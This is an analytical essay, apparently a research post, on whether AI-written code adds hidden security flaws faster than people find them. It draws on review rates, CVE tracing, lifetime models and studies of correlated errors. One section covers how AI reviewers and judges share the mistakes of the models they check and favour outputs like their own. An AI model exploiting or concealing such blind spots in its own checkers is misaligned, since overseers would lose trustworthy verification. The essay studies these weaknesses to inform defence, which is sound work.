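This is one company with private code and no limit on what it spent on AI tools, so it probably shows the shift in a strong form. Open-source data point the same way but less clearly. At the 224 AI organisations, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors cause it. For the stock of hidden flaws, the unweighted figure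 matters more, because a thousand unread changes can hold as many flaws whether they come from one person or a thousand. Among the contributors that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calls "fleet operators", whose work shows strong signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, so they had less review than others even before agents were in use.

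*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most pull requests written by a person with AI without any explicit review. Two-thirds of those pull requests came from people who did not own the code they were changing, and projects approved them faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members. When people wrote changes without AI, outsiders waited longer than core members. Projects seem to have been less cautious than usual with outsiders who used AI, although caution would be most useful there.

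Other evidence suggests that people read AI-written changes more closely. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, but that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. Comments are a doubtful measure of human attention, however, because review bots wrote about half of them at the company that He and colleagues studied. Even so, AI-authored pull requests there received about 9% more human comments than others of the same size by the same author. People who engaged with AI-written changes seem to have read them at least as carefully as before, but fewer changes received any human engagement.

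### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. He et al. expected that lenient review would let more defects through and lead to more reverts. But the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and the share that developers merged stayed roughly level, going from 91% to 85%. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature within 7 or 14 days.

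The researchers reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but nobody reverts a change because of a flaw they haven't noticed. When OpenSSL's developers learned of Heartbleed, they added a check instead of reverting the heartbeat feature, so a revert count would have missed the flaw even after its discovery.

A company's revert rate can barely change even when the number of vulnerabilities in its new code doubles. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company merges 10,000 changes, of which 100 contain a vulnerability, and its developers revert 200 for various reasons. Review then gets worse, and the number of changes with a vulnerability rises to 200. By the formula fitted to the lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, people find about 0.9% of vulnerabilities within 14 days, so the 100 extra flaws would cause about one extra revert in the first two weeks, on top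 of the usual 200. Even after a year they would cause at most about 22, and probably fewer, because developers tend to repair an old flaw rather than remove the change that contained it.

He and colleagues give further reasons for caution. The company may have applied its AI label mostly to safer changes. Reverts also come after the changes they undo, so when the number of changes grows quickly, reverts make up a smaller share of them even if quality is constant.

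### Flaws per line and per change

Directly counting the flaws in AI-written and human-written code is a fairer test. Studies that do this have conflicting results, mainly because they examine different kinds of AI-written code.

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java from human developers and three models. The models' code contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. The study looked at unedited model output, and the three models are now old. *Why LLMs are plateauing*, a TechRadar article by an executive at Veracode, a security company that sells code checking, reports that models wrote secure code in only about 55% of the tasks in a Veracode test, although OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models did so in 70% or more. Veracode's figure has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would do better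 on the same tasks.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, looked instead at code that developers had decided to keep. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment described. They matched that code with human code of similar length from the same project and language, written before the project's first sign of AI use. The automatic checker CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code.

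The overall alert rate was about a quarter lower for AI-written code than for human code, but most of that gap has little to do with security. About 70% of it comes from the two most common alerts, which flag unused or pointless code and make up 51% of the human alerts and 45% of the AI ones. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical, at 0.51 for AI-written code and 0.52 for human code. The high-risk rate was higher for AI in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and lower in C++, Java and Python. The result for C is a bad sign, because Heartbleed and the other old memory errors were in that language.

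The sample also has biases. Developers who label their AI-written code may check it more carefully. But the human code came from mature, stable periods of each project, after people had had time to fix its worst mistakes.

Liu and colleagues analysed 302,579 commits signed by AI tools in 6,299 popular projects. They ran automatic checkers on each file before and after the commit and counted the new issues on the changed lines. Depending on the tool, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits added at least one issue. Nearly nine in ten issues were untidy code rather than errors, and about 5% concerned security. AI commits added roughly one and a half times as many security issues as they removed, but the study has no human baseline to show whether that is unusual.

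The most common correctness error was a reference to something the program never defines. The program fails as soon as it reaches that line, so the error is unlikely to stay hidden for long in code that people use. The most common security issue was path traversal, in which an attacker who controls part of a file name can reach files outside the intended folder. This is a failure to check input, a kind of mistake that the Chromium OS reviewers usually missed.

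Another approach is to trace bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs. In the census of 180 million repositories, AI commits preceded human bug fixes less often than chance would predict. The census attributes this mainly to developers giving agents bug-fixing and maintenance work, so it may not mean that AI-written code is sound. The census also covers only bugs that people have found.

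Experiments that randomly assign developers to work with or without AI would provide better evidence. Panorama's *Vibe Coding* describes a small experiment in which 44 professionals did security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Copilot improved some aspects of how the code worked but made no significant difference to its security, and many of the developers didn't notice that their solutions were insecure. As late as September 2026, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* called direct comparisons of the security of human-written and AI-written code "narrower" than the rest of a fragmented literature.

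AI-written code that developers have edited and accepted seems to have about as many serious flaws per line as human code, but more lines would still mean more flaws. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI use was associated with about 2.2 times as many changed lines per developer. If the rate of flaws per line stayed the same, each developer would introduce about 2.2 times as many flaws.

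### CVEs traced to AI tools

Since May 2025, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* has publicly listed vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. By 24 March 2026, it had linked 78 to AI, 43 of them critical or high in severity. A researcher on the project said in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that nobody had tracked such vulnerabilities before. The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Panorama found that the total was still 78 in the summer and that the list had no coverage after March, so it cannot show whether the rise continued.

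*About Vibe Security Radar*, from Georgia Tech's SSLab, describes a system that collects public security advisories, finds the commit that fixed each flaw, and uses git blame to trace the fix to earlier commits. The system checks those commits for the signatures of 40 AI tools. An AI model then judges whether each signed commit caused the flaw.

The method misses cases at every step. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories had a fix for the system to trace. Many AI-written changes have no signature, because the tool leaves none or the developer removes it. Tracing often picks the wrong commit, as it did in the older studies of lifetimes, and *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) notes that using AI agents for tracing reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. The method can also count human-written changes as AI-written, since *Agents on the Patch Path*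 (2026) points out that commit signatures are self-declared and a tool's name can match a person's. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the project's founder thinks the true number is five to ten times higher, which would be about 390 to 780. That is a guess, but a large undercount is very likely.

The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 advisories with a known fix. Whether that share is high depends on how much AI-written code there was and how old it was. Under the lifetime formula, about 22% of the flaws fixed at any time are less than a year old. If AI tools had signed 4% of all commits for exactly one year and none before, and their code was as flawed as other code, signed AI commits would account for 4% of that 22%, or about 0.9% of the fixes. The actual 0.7% is close, so the list is no evidence that AI-written code is unusually dangerous or unusually safe. The inputs are too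 rough to support a stronger conclusion. For example, the 4% covers only one tool, and AI tools signed far fewer commits a year earlier.

By the same reasoning, the monthly count would rise steeply even if the quality of AI-written code never changed, because there is more of it every month and people have had longer to find its flaws. A few projects can also dominate the list. Five of the ten most recent entries were in OpenClaw, a program that lets people direct AI agents through chat services. One of these flaws let everybody in if the owner turned on the list of permitted users but left it empty. It was short-lived, affecting only two releases, but a list that began in 2025 can contain only short-lived flaws in AI-written code.

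### How long AI-written code and its flaws last

Several studies have measured how soon someone changes or deletes AI-written lines. One found that human-written lines survived longer than those from every agent, but it followed them for only three weeks. Another, by Xia and Miller, tracked lines in 182 repositories for up to a year and found no significant difference in survival, although developers made more bug-fixing changes to the AI-written lines.

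Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, investigated why such studies disagree by analysing 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in nearly all the analyses. When the researchers treated every line as separate evidence, people seemed to change code from Devin, an agent that works on its own, sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. But one commit often changes hundreds of lines, so the lines are not separate evidence. When the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than chance would produce. They also found that the extra bug-fixing in Xia and Miller's results depended on how the analyst identifies bug fixes.

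How long a line of code survives is weak evidence of how long a flaw survives. Unchanged code may be sound or may contain dormant flaws, and developers may remove a line for reasons unrelated to any flaw in it.

Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues that AI commits had introduced were still in the latest version of the code by early 2026. The share was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%). Under the lifetime formula, about 83% of vulnerabilities would still be there after nine months.

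This doesn't mean that people find vulnerabilities in AI-written code faster than in human-written code. Most issues in the study were problems like unused variables, and free tools can list all of them, so maintainers who run such a tool can clear them in an afternoon. The flat figures suggest that developers fix most issues within weeks and leave the rest. A web request with no time limit, which Devin introduced in December 2024, was still there when the researchers looked. The researchers' manual check also found about 15% of the survival results wrong.

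None of this can show how many flaws in AI-written code will last ten years, because the code is too young. In the pull requests from early 2024 at the 224 AI organisations, the researchers found no traces of AI. Right-censoring affects the newest kernel bugs too, but here it affects all the data, so early results can't settle the matter. Suppose, for example, that AI tools introduce 1,000 flaws. In case A, people find 22% of the remaining flaws every year. In case B, 900 of the flaws are slightly easier to find and the other 100 are very hard, so each year people find 24% of the remaining easier flaws but only 2% of the remaining hard ones.

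| Years since the flaws entered the code | Still hidden in case A | Still hidden in case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 782 |
| 2 | 608 | 616 |
| 10 | 83 | 140 |
| 20 | 7 | 70 |

After two years, the cases differ by eight flaws in a thousand, which is far less than the error in tracing flaws to their origins. After 20 years, case B has ten times as many flaws left as case A. Current data would look the same whether AI systems were already producing a new class of very hard-to-find flaws or producing fewer such flaws than people do.

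### Rewriting

Faster coding can also remove flaws before anyone finds them. In a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote a database query that may have allowed SQL injection, and the unsafe code disappeared several weeks later when the maintainer reorganised it, according to Liu and colleagues. A flaw removed this way before anyone reports it never receives a CVE number. If programmers replaced code as fast as people found flaws in it, rewriting would remove half of all flaws before anyone found them, and the average lifetime of the other half would fall from 4.1 years to about two. Measured lifetimes could therefore fall in future even if nobody gets better at finding flaws.

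So far, AI tools seem to speed up work on new code more than on old. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% more in older ones, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. If that is typical, AI is rewriting the least code where ten-year-old flaws are most likely. This could change, since Google claims that engineers and agents together completed one complex migration of old code six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier.

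Rewriting software in another language changes which flaws are possible. The developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, moved it to Rust. As in Android's new code, that should prevent most memory errors, except where programmers switch off Rust's checks. It would not remove a flaw like Log4Shell, because a faithful translation would keep the unsafe feature. Translation can also bring back flaws that had been fixed. Old code often contains odd-looking checks that someone added after a bug, and a programmer or model that doesn't know the reason for one may leave it out. The flaw's lifetime then starts again from zero.

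## Whether AI reviewers miss what AI writers get wrong

At the company that He and colleagues studied, models now write most new code and are often its main reviewers. A reviewer helps only if it notices the kinds of mistake the writer makes, and two models trained on much the same code may make mistakes in the same places. Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they hoped that programmers working separately would make different mistakes.

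### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people separately write the same program from one specification. A machine runs all the versions and acts on the majority answer. The Airbus A310's flap controls used two versions and disconnected if their outputs differed. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

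*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

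Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. The researchers' test statistic implies that this would have happened on only about 126 cases if the failures had been independent. On two cases, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and all the shared faults that the researchers had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. In one, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which it could do by measuring the angle at one of them. More than one student remembered that the angle could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180.

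Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and testing might be most likely to catch unusual mistakes, leaving the ones people tend to share. If so, the problem of shared mistakes is worst for dormant vulnerabilities, which by definition survived the early checks.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had studied one small program and claimed only that combining several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that the method is useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the shared faults and concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent them.

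### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how people who never communicate can fail together. For each input, imagine the share of all programmers whose version would get it wrong, and call this the input's difficulty. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both fail on an input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, that gives

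P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The failures are independent only if the variance in difficulty is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Suppose that, on average, 1% of programmers get an input wrong. If that rate is the same for every input, two versions fail together on one input in 10,000. If no programmer gets nine-tenths of the inputs wrong and 10% of programmers get each of the others wrong, the average is still 1%, but two versions fail together on one input in 1,000.

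*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programmers who use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two different methods can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A fairly weak checker can therefore be more useful than a strong one if it is good at the things the writer is bad at.

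### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose a model writes 10,000 changes and makes an error in 5% of them, or 500. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the writer's errors and it misses 5% of the errors, 25 get through. If the checker tends to miss what the writer gets wrong and overlooks half of the errors, 250 get through. With the second checker, the writer would have to make a tenth as many errors for only 25 to get through.

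A second independent checker would cut the 25 remaining errors to about one. A second pass by the correlated checker would leave all 250 if it always overlooked the same ones, as can happen with human reviewers who share habits.

Testing a checker on planted errors, the usual method, can also hide the problem. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and poor at catching those of the model it is checking, so it has to be tested on that model's own errors. A checker that finds 95% of planted errors could still be the one that lets 250 through. Microsoft's system found all 21 planted flaws in its test, but that is weak evidence of how well it would check code written by a related model.

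### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and design.

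Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions. Examiners write wrong options to be tempting, so people who got a question wrong would also pick the same wrong option more often than chance. The study did not test people for comparison.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. In its simplest form the measure is

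(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they do so on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

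They then had nine models mark, without an answer key, 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Using a different model as the judge is therefore not enough to avoid this bias if the two models are alike. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

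Newer evidence is less discouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined three leading models that checked whether an AI agent's coding work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 20.6% on average, though that may be no lower than chance would predict. If overlap means the number of shared errors divided by the number of errors that either model made, two independent checkers that were each wrong on a fifth of the items would overlap by about 11%.

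### Models writing the same program

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. It combined 23 models with three programming languages to get 69 attempts at the missile program, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million random cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

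Two of the program's 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Many versions made this mistake, across all three languages and several different agents. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one version to 131 for a group of three, but the worst groups of three failed 419 times.

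Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. The share rose to 72% on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed value, which is a bad sign for security because attackers choose extreme inputs. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the expected gain.

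In this study, stronger models had more distinctive failures, the reverse of what Kim and Goel found with multiple-choice questions. The results may be compatible, because weak models writing code share simple errors that strong ones avoid. The 1986 students' programs also failed on some of the same inputs, so these results don't show that AI writers are more alike than human ones.

### Models reviewing AI-written code

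Reviewing code is easier for a model than writing a second version, because a model can recognise a mistake that it would have made itself. In *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), models reviewed 89 of their own flawed programs and identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. But every program in that test was flawed, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five models often rejected correct code.

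*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models update old code and then asked each one whether its new version still behaved the same. In 262 cases it didn't, and the model approved its own error in 83 of them (32%). Five models approved almost none of their own errors, while five others approved 20% to 100% of theirs. How often a model made errors did not predict how well it caught them.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models reviewed their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could read and rewrite a solution but not run it. The table gives the share of final solutions that passed all the tests.

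| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 wrong drafts, and Claude repaired 26 of them. Claude's drafts included only ten failures, and each model repaired three. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's working solutions. Ten failures are too few to give a reliable rate, but the errors of Claude, the better writer, seem to have been harder for both models to catch.

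Swapping the reviewer changes both its ability and its independence, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) has the same problem. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 43% of 150 planted errors, and replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 57%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Song, the sole author, excluded one set of records because their origin couldn't be confirmed.

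The best evidence that models are specifically bad at spotting their own errors comes from outside programming. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had produced them. Each was more likely to accept its own, even after the analysis adjusted for lenient judges and for answers that fooled every judge. In code, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that four of its five most reliable judges did not overrate their own work more than other models' work.

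Models catch many of their own errors, but the share they missed in these tests ranged from almost none to all. That range includes both the 5% and the 50% used in the worked example.

### Flaws learned from old code

While a flaw is dormant, it looks like accepted code, so a model trained on that code gets no signal that the flaw is a mistake. An AI reviewer trained on the same code may also have learned to accept the flaw.

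Blain and Noiseux asked seven models for 500 programs each. All seven commonly made the same mistake found in the picture viewer, reserving memory for n items without checking for an overflow. In a smaller test, telling models to write secure code cut the overall share of flawed programs only from 65% to 61% and made almost no difference to memory errors. The researchers say the models omit the check because most C code on the internet lacks it.

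That is plausible, but they did not examine the training data. They also run the company whose tool counted the flaws. The tool looks for a value of n that causes an overflow, but whether an attacker could supply that value depends on the rest of the program.

Other studies support the general idea. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) had seven older models complete code where programmers had made mistakes, and 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the original ones. A review, *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), found ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to weaknesses in generated code. Not every AI bug is inherited, though. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) describes some that are uncommon in human code, such as references to objects that don't exist, but these rarely stay hidden for long.

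### One mistake in thousands of projects

If a model tends to make a particular mistake, that mistake can end up in every project that uses the model. A flaw in a shared library spreads as widely but needs only one repair at the source. If a model had written Log4j's unsafe feature separately into each of the nearly 7,000 open-source projects that used the library, every project would have needed its own repair, and a list of their libraries would not have shown which projects were affected.

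Repetition also makes a flaw easier to eliminate once someone has recognised it. A researcher can then write a rule that describes the mistake and search all public code for it, as Forescout did with its 32 rules for network software.

How soon someone first finds a repeated mistake depends on why it is hidden. Suppose a thousand projects contain the same mistake. If people discovered each copy independently, at the rate that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, someone would find the first after about a day and a half on average. But whatever hides one copy probably hides the others, so the wait could be closer to the four years that a single flaw lasts. Once someone finds one copy, a search could find most of the rest within days. An attacker could run the same search, and researchers who might help couldn't search private code.

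Some mistakes are also much easier to search for than others. A rule can list every use of a dangerous function, but a missing permission check leaves nothing to search for. Ordinary tools missed even the memory overflow. Blain and Noiseux ran six of them on 90 flawed programs. For each program, their own tool had calculated a value that triggers the flaw, but the six tools together flagged only two of the programs.

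### Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement

AI reviewers' finds in old code suggest that they differ from human reviewers, but that difference may help less when a model wrote the code. Claude Mythos Preview found an OpenBSD flaw that careful people had missed for 27 years. By Littlewood and Miller's reasoning, a different method should find such flaws. But people wrote that code, so the AI reader differed from the writer. When a model writes the code, the reader that differs most from the writer may be a person, and people are reading a smaller share of changes.

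Tests, type systems and proofs offer another kind of difference, because a computer carries them out mechanically. But a test covers only the inputs that somebody chose. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, all 48 programs had passed 200 random tests, and 21 still failed at least one of the next million. If a model writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that when models judged their own test cases, most of their errors were accepting wrong ones. Fuzzing avoids some of these problems, but it mainly detects crashes.

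A type system is a set of rules that a language's compiler enforces on every line, whoever wrote it. Rust's rules prevent most uses of memory after it has been released, and Rust stops a program that tries to read past the end of a block, so Heartbleed would have caused a crash instead of a leak. The rules don't check whether the program does what it is supposed to do. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the Rust versions failed on only two of the 15 conditions, fewer than the Python or Pascal versions, but those two were the ones with the wrong circle. Seventeen Rust versions of one program are weak evidence that the language prevents other mistakes.

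A proof covers every possible input, but only for the property someone wrote down. An attempt to prove that "a reply never contains data that the request didn't" would have failed on OpenSSL's heartbeat code. But a proof that "Log4j replaces each placeholder with the right value" could have succeeded on the code behind Log4Shell.

Models can write these properties too, but they can make the same mistakes as each other. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compared pairs of wrong specifications that models had written for the same task. The two specifications were wrong in exactly the same way in 25% of pairs on one set of tasks and 10% on another. Writing them in deliberately different formal languages reduced the figures to 22% and 6%. A person could do better by checking the property directly, since it is often a line or two long while the code may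 run to thousands.

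## How the base rate could change

The vulnerability lifetimes in the code histories come from software that people wrote and searched for flaws. AI systems are taking over part of both jobs, which changes how many new flaws enter the code each year and how quickly somebody finds them. A reader can work out the effect of each change on paper with a small model.

### A model of the hidden flaws

The stock of hidden flaws behaves like water in a bath with the tap running and the plug out. Water drains faster when the bath is fuller, so the level settles where the drain carries away as much as the tap supplies. Let N be the number of new flaws a year, r the discovery rate and H the number of hidden flaws. People find about r × H flaws a year, and the stock stops changing when that equals N, so

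H = N / r

The mean lifetime is 1/r. Alexopoulos and colleagues measured 4.1 years, which makes r about 0.24 a year. If programmers add 1,000 flaws a year, the stock settles at 1,000 × 4.1, or 4,100. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses the same kind of equation for a company's computer systems, with an extra term for flaws that disappear when someone rewrites or retires the code. The cases below omit that term.

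| Case | New flaws a year | Mean lifetime | Hidden flaws in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 4.1 years | 4,100 |
| Three times the flaws, same discovery rate | 3,000 | 4.1 years | 12,300 |
| Three times the flaws, three times the discovery rate | 3,000 | 1.4 years | 4,100 |
| Three times the code, same total human attention | 3,000 | 12.3 years | 36,900 |
| AI review finds 90% of flaws ten times faster | 1,000 | 0.8 years | 780 |

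If the number of new flaws triples but each one is as likely to be found as before, the number of hidden flaws triples while their lifetimes stay the same, so tracking lifetimes alone would miss the increase. If the discovery rate for each flaw triples too, lifetimes fall to a third, but attackers have as many hidden flaws to look for as they did before either change.

The outcome is much worse if human attention stays fixed while the code triples. The same people spread the same hours over three times the code, so each flaw is a third as likely to be found in a given year. With three times as many flaws each lasting three times as long, the stock eventually becomes nine times as large. Even if the code tripled overnight, the stock would be about 3.7 times its old size after five years and 5.5 times after ten.

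With AI review, 90% of the flaws last 0.41 years on average and the other 10% still last 4.1, so the mean is

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × 4.1 = 0.78 years

The hard flaws are a tenth of those that programmers add but more than half of those still hidden (410 of 780). They also limit how far faster detection of the easy flaws can reduce the mean time a flaw stays hidden. If AI review found the easy flaws a hundred times faster instead of ten, that mean would fall only to 0.45 years.

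These cases can also happen together. Suppose the code triples, AI review handles 90% of the flaws, and the same people as before search all of the code for the rest. The mean lifetime would fall to 1.6 years, but the stock of hidden flaws would rise to about 4,800.

The stock of flaws can also fall while their mean lifetime stays the same. Carlini and colleagues expect that in the long run defenders will use models to fix bugs before new code ships. If AI review caught the easy 90% before release, only 100 flaws a year would enter, and the stock would settle at 410, the lowest figure of all. But those 100 would be the hard ones, with a mean lifetime of 4.1 years, the same as at the start. The lifetime of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how safe software is without an estimate of how many flaws enter.

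### Measurements and guesses

The 4.1-year figure was measured, but only from flaws that people had found in eleven C and C++ projects. The threefold rise in new flaws has some support, though it comes from one company and one automatic checker. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the volume of changes grew 3.1 times, and the checker raised about as many high-risk alerts per line for AI-written code on GitHub as for human code. Constant human attention is an extreme assumption, since the same company had 1.5 times as many reviewers by the end of the study.

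The tenfold speed-up is a guess, but some evidence supports it. Anthropic says that several of its partners now find bugs more than ten times as fast. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox through 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The research institute Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large organisations and found more than 3.5 times as many in June 2026 as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It warns that part of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for vulnerabilities.

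All of these figures count flaws found, which is r × H, not r alone. When a search begins, ten times the finds means ten times the rate, because H has not yet shrunk. Later H shrinks, and the finds fall back to N however good the tools are, because people can't keep finding more flaws than programmers add. The jump in CVEs should therefore fade. If it hasn't faded in a few years, either programmers are adding many more flaws or searchers are still working through previously unchecked code.

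The 90% is a pure guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If AI review speeds up the discovery of only 75% of flaws, the mean lifetime is 1.3 years. If it speeds up the discovery of 40%, the share of known flaws that Forescout's system found in network software, the mean is 2.6 years.

### Clearing old code once

Faghani separates two effects of faster discovery. Flaws already in old code produce a single surge of findings, and new code then supplies a steady stream for as long as programmers keep writing it.

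In the model, AI review reduces the stock of easy flaws from 3,690 to a steady 369, which produces a one-time surge of about 3,300 extra discoveries. People would find about 4,000 flaws in the first year instead of the usual 1,000, about 1,270 in the second, and 1,000 a year after that.

Most of the flaws found in the first year would be old, with an average age of about 3.8 years. Measured lifetimes would barely fall at first, although a flaw added that year would last only 0.8 years on average. This model predicts headlines like those in 2026 about 20-year-old flaws at the start of a successful clearance, but the headlines would look much the same if the searchers were making little progress.

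Some new code may not last long enough for any of this to matter. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, imagines people asking an AI system for a program, such as a spreadsheet, and deleting it after use, along with any flaws in it. But nobody would have checked the program for flaws, and the same model might make the same mistake in the next one.

### How slow repairs limit the gain

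A flaw's lifetime runs until the fix, so faster discovery shortens lifetimes only as far as maintainers can keep up. Suppose they can repair 1,100 flaws a year, slightly more than programmers add. After the surge, they have a backlog of 3,300 extra flaws and can reduce it by only 100 a year, so clearing it takes 33 years. At the backlog's peak, a newly reported flaw would wait almost three years if maintainers took reports in order, and the mean lifetime of new flaws would be about 3.6 years instead of 0.8. If maintainers could repair 2,000 a year, they would clear the backlog in a little over three years.

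Even without a queue, repair time limits how much faster discovery can shorten lifetimes. Kumari (2026), in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, reports a study, cited by IBM and Red Hat, in which high and critical flaws in applications took an average of 55 days to fix. If 55 of the 1,501 days in the mean lifetime were repair time, finding flaws ten times faster would make lifetimes about 7.5 times shorter, and finding them a hundred times faster would make them only about 22 times shorter. IBM and Red Hat also cite a half-life of 358 days for flaws in the outside components that companies use, which means about half are still in use a year later. Most of that delay comes after the maintainers' fix, so it doesn't count towards the lifetime.

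Checking reports is part of the delay in fixing flaws. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, split the cost of a repaired flaw into generating suspicions, checking them, preparing a fix, and getting it reviewed and released. Making discovery cheaper changes the total little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model produces 100 suspicions for $20 each, a person spends two hours checking each one, half are real, and each real one takes ten hours to repair and release. At $100 an hour, the total is $72,000, including $2,000 for the model, so a free model would save less than 3%.

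False alarms also make up a larger share of a tool's reports as the code improves. Suppose a tool finds half the flaws in a project and always raises 20 false alarms. Half of its reports are real if the project has 40 hidden flaws, but only two of 22 are real if it has four. This may partly explain the results for curl, whose code many people had already searched for flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

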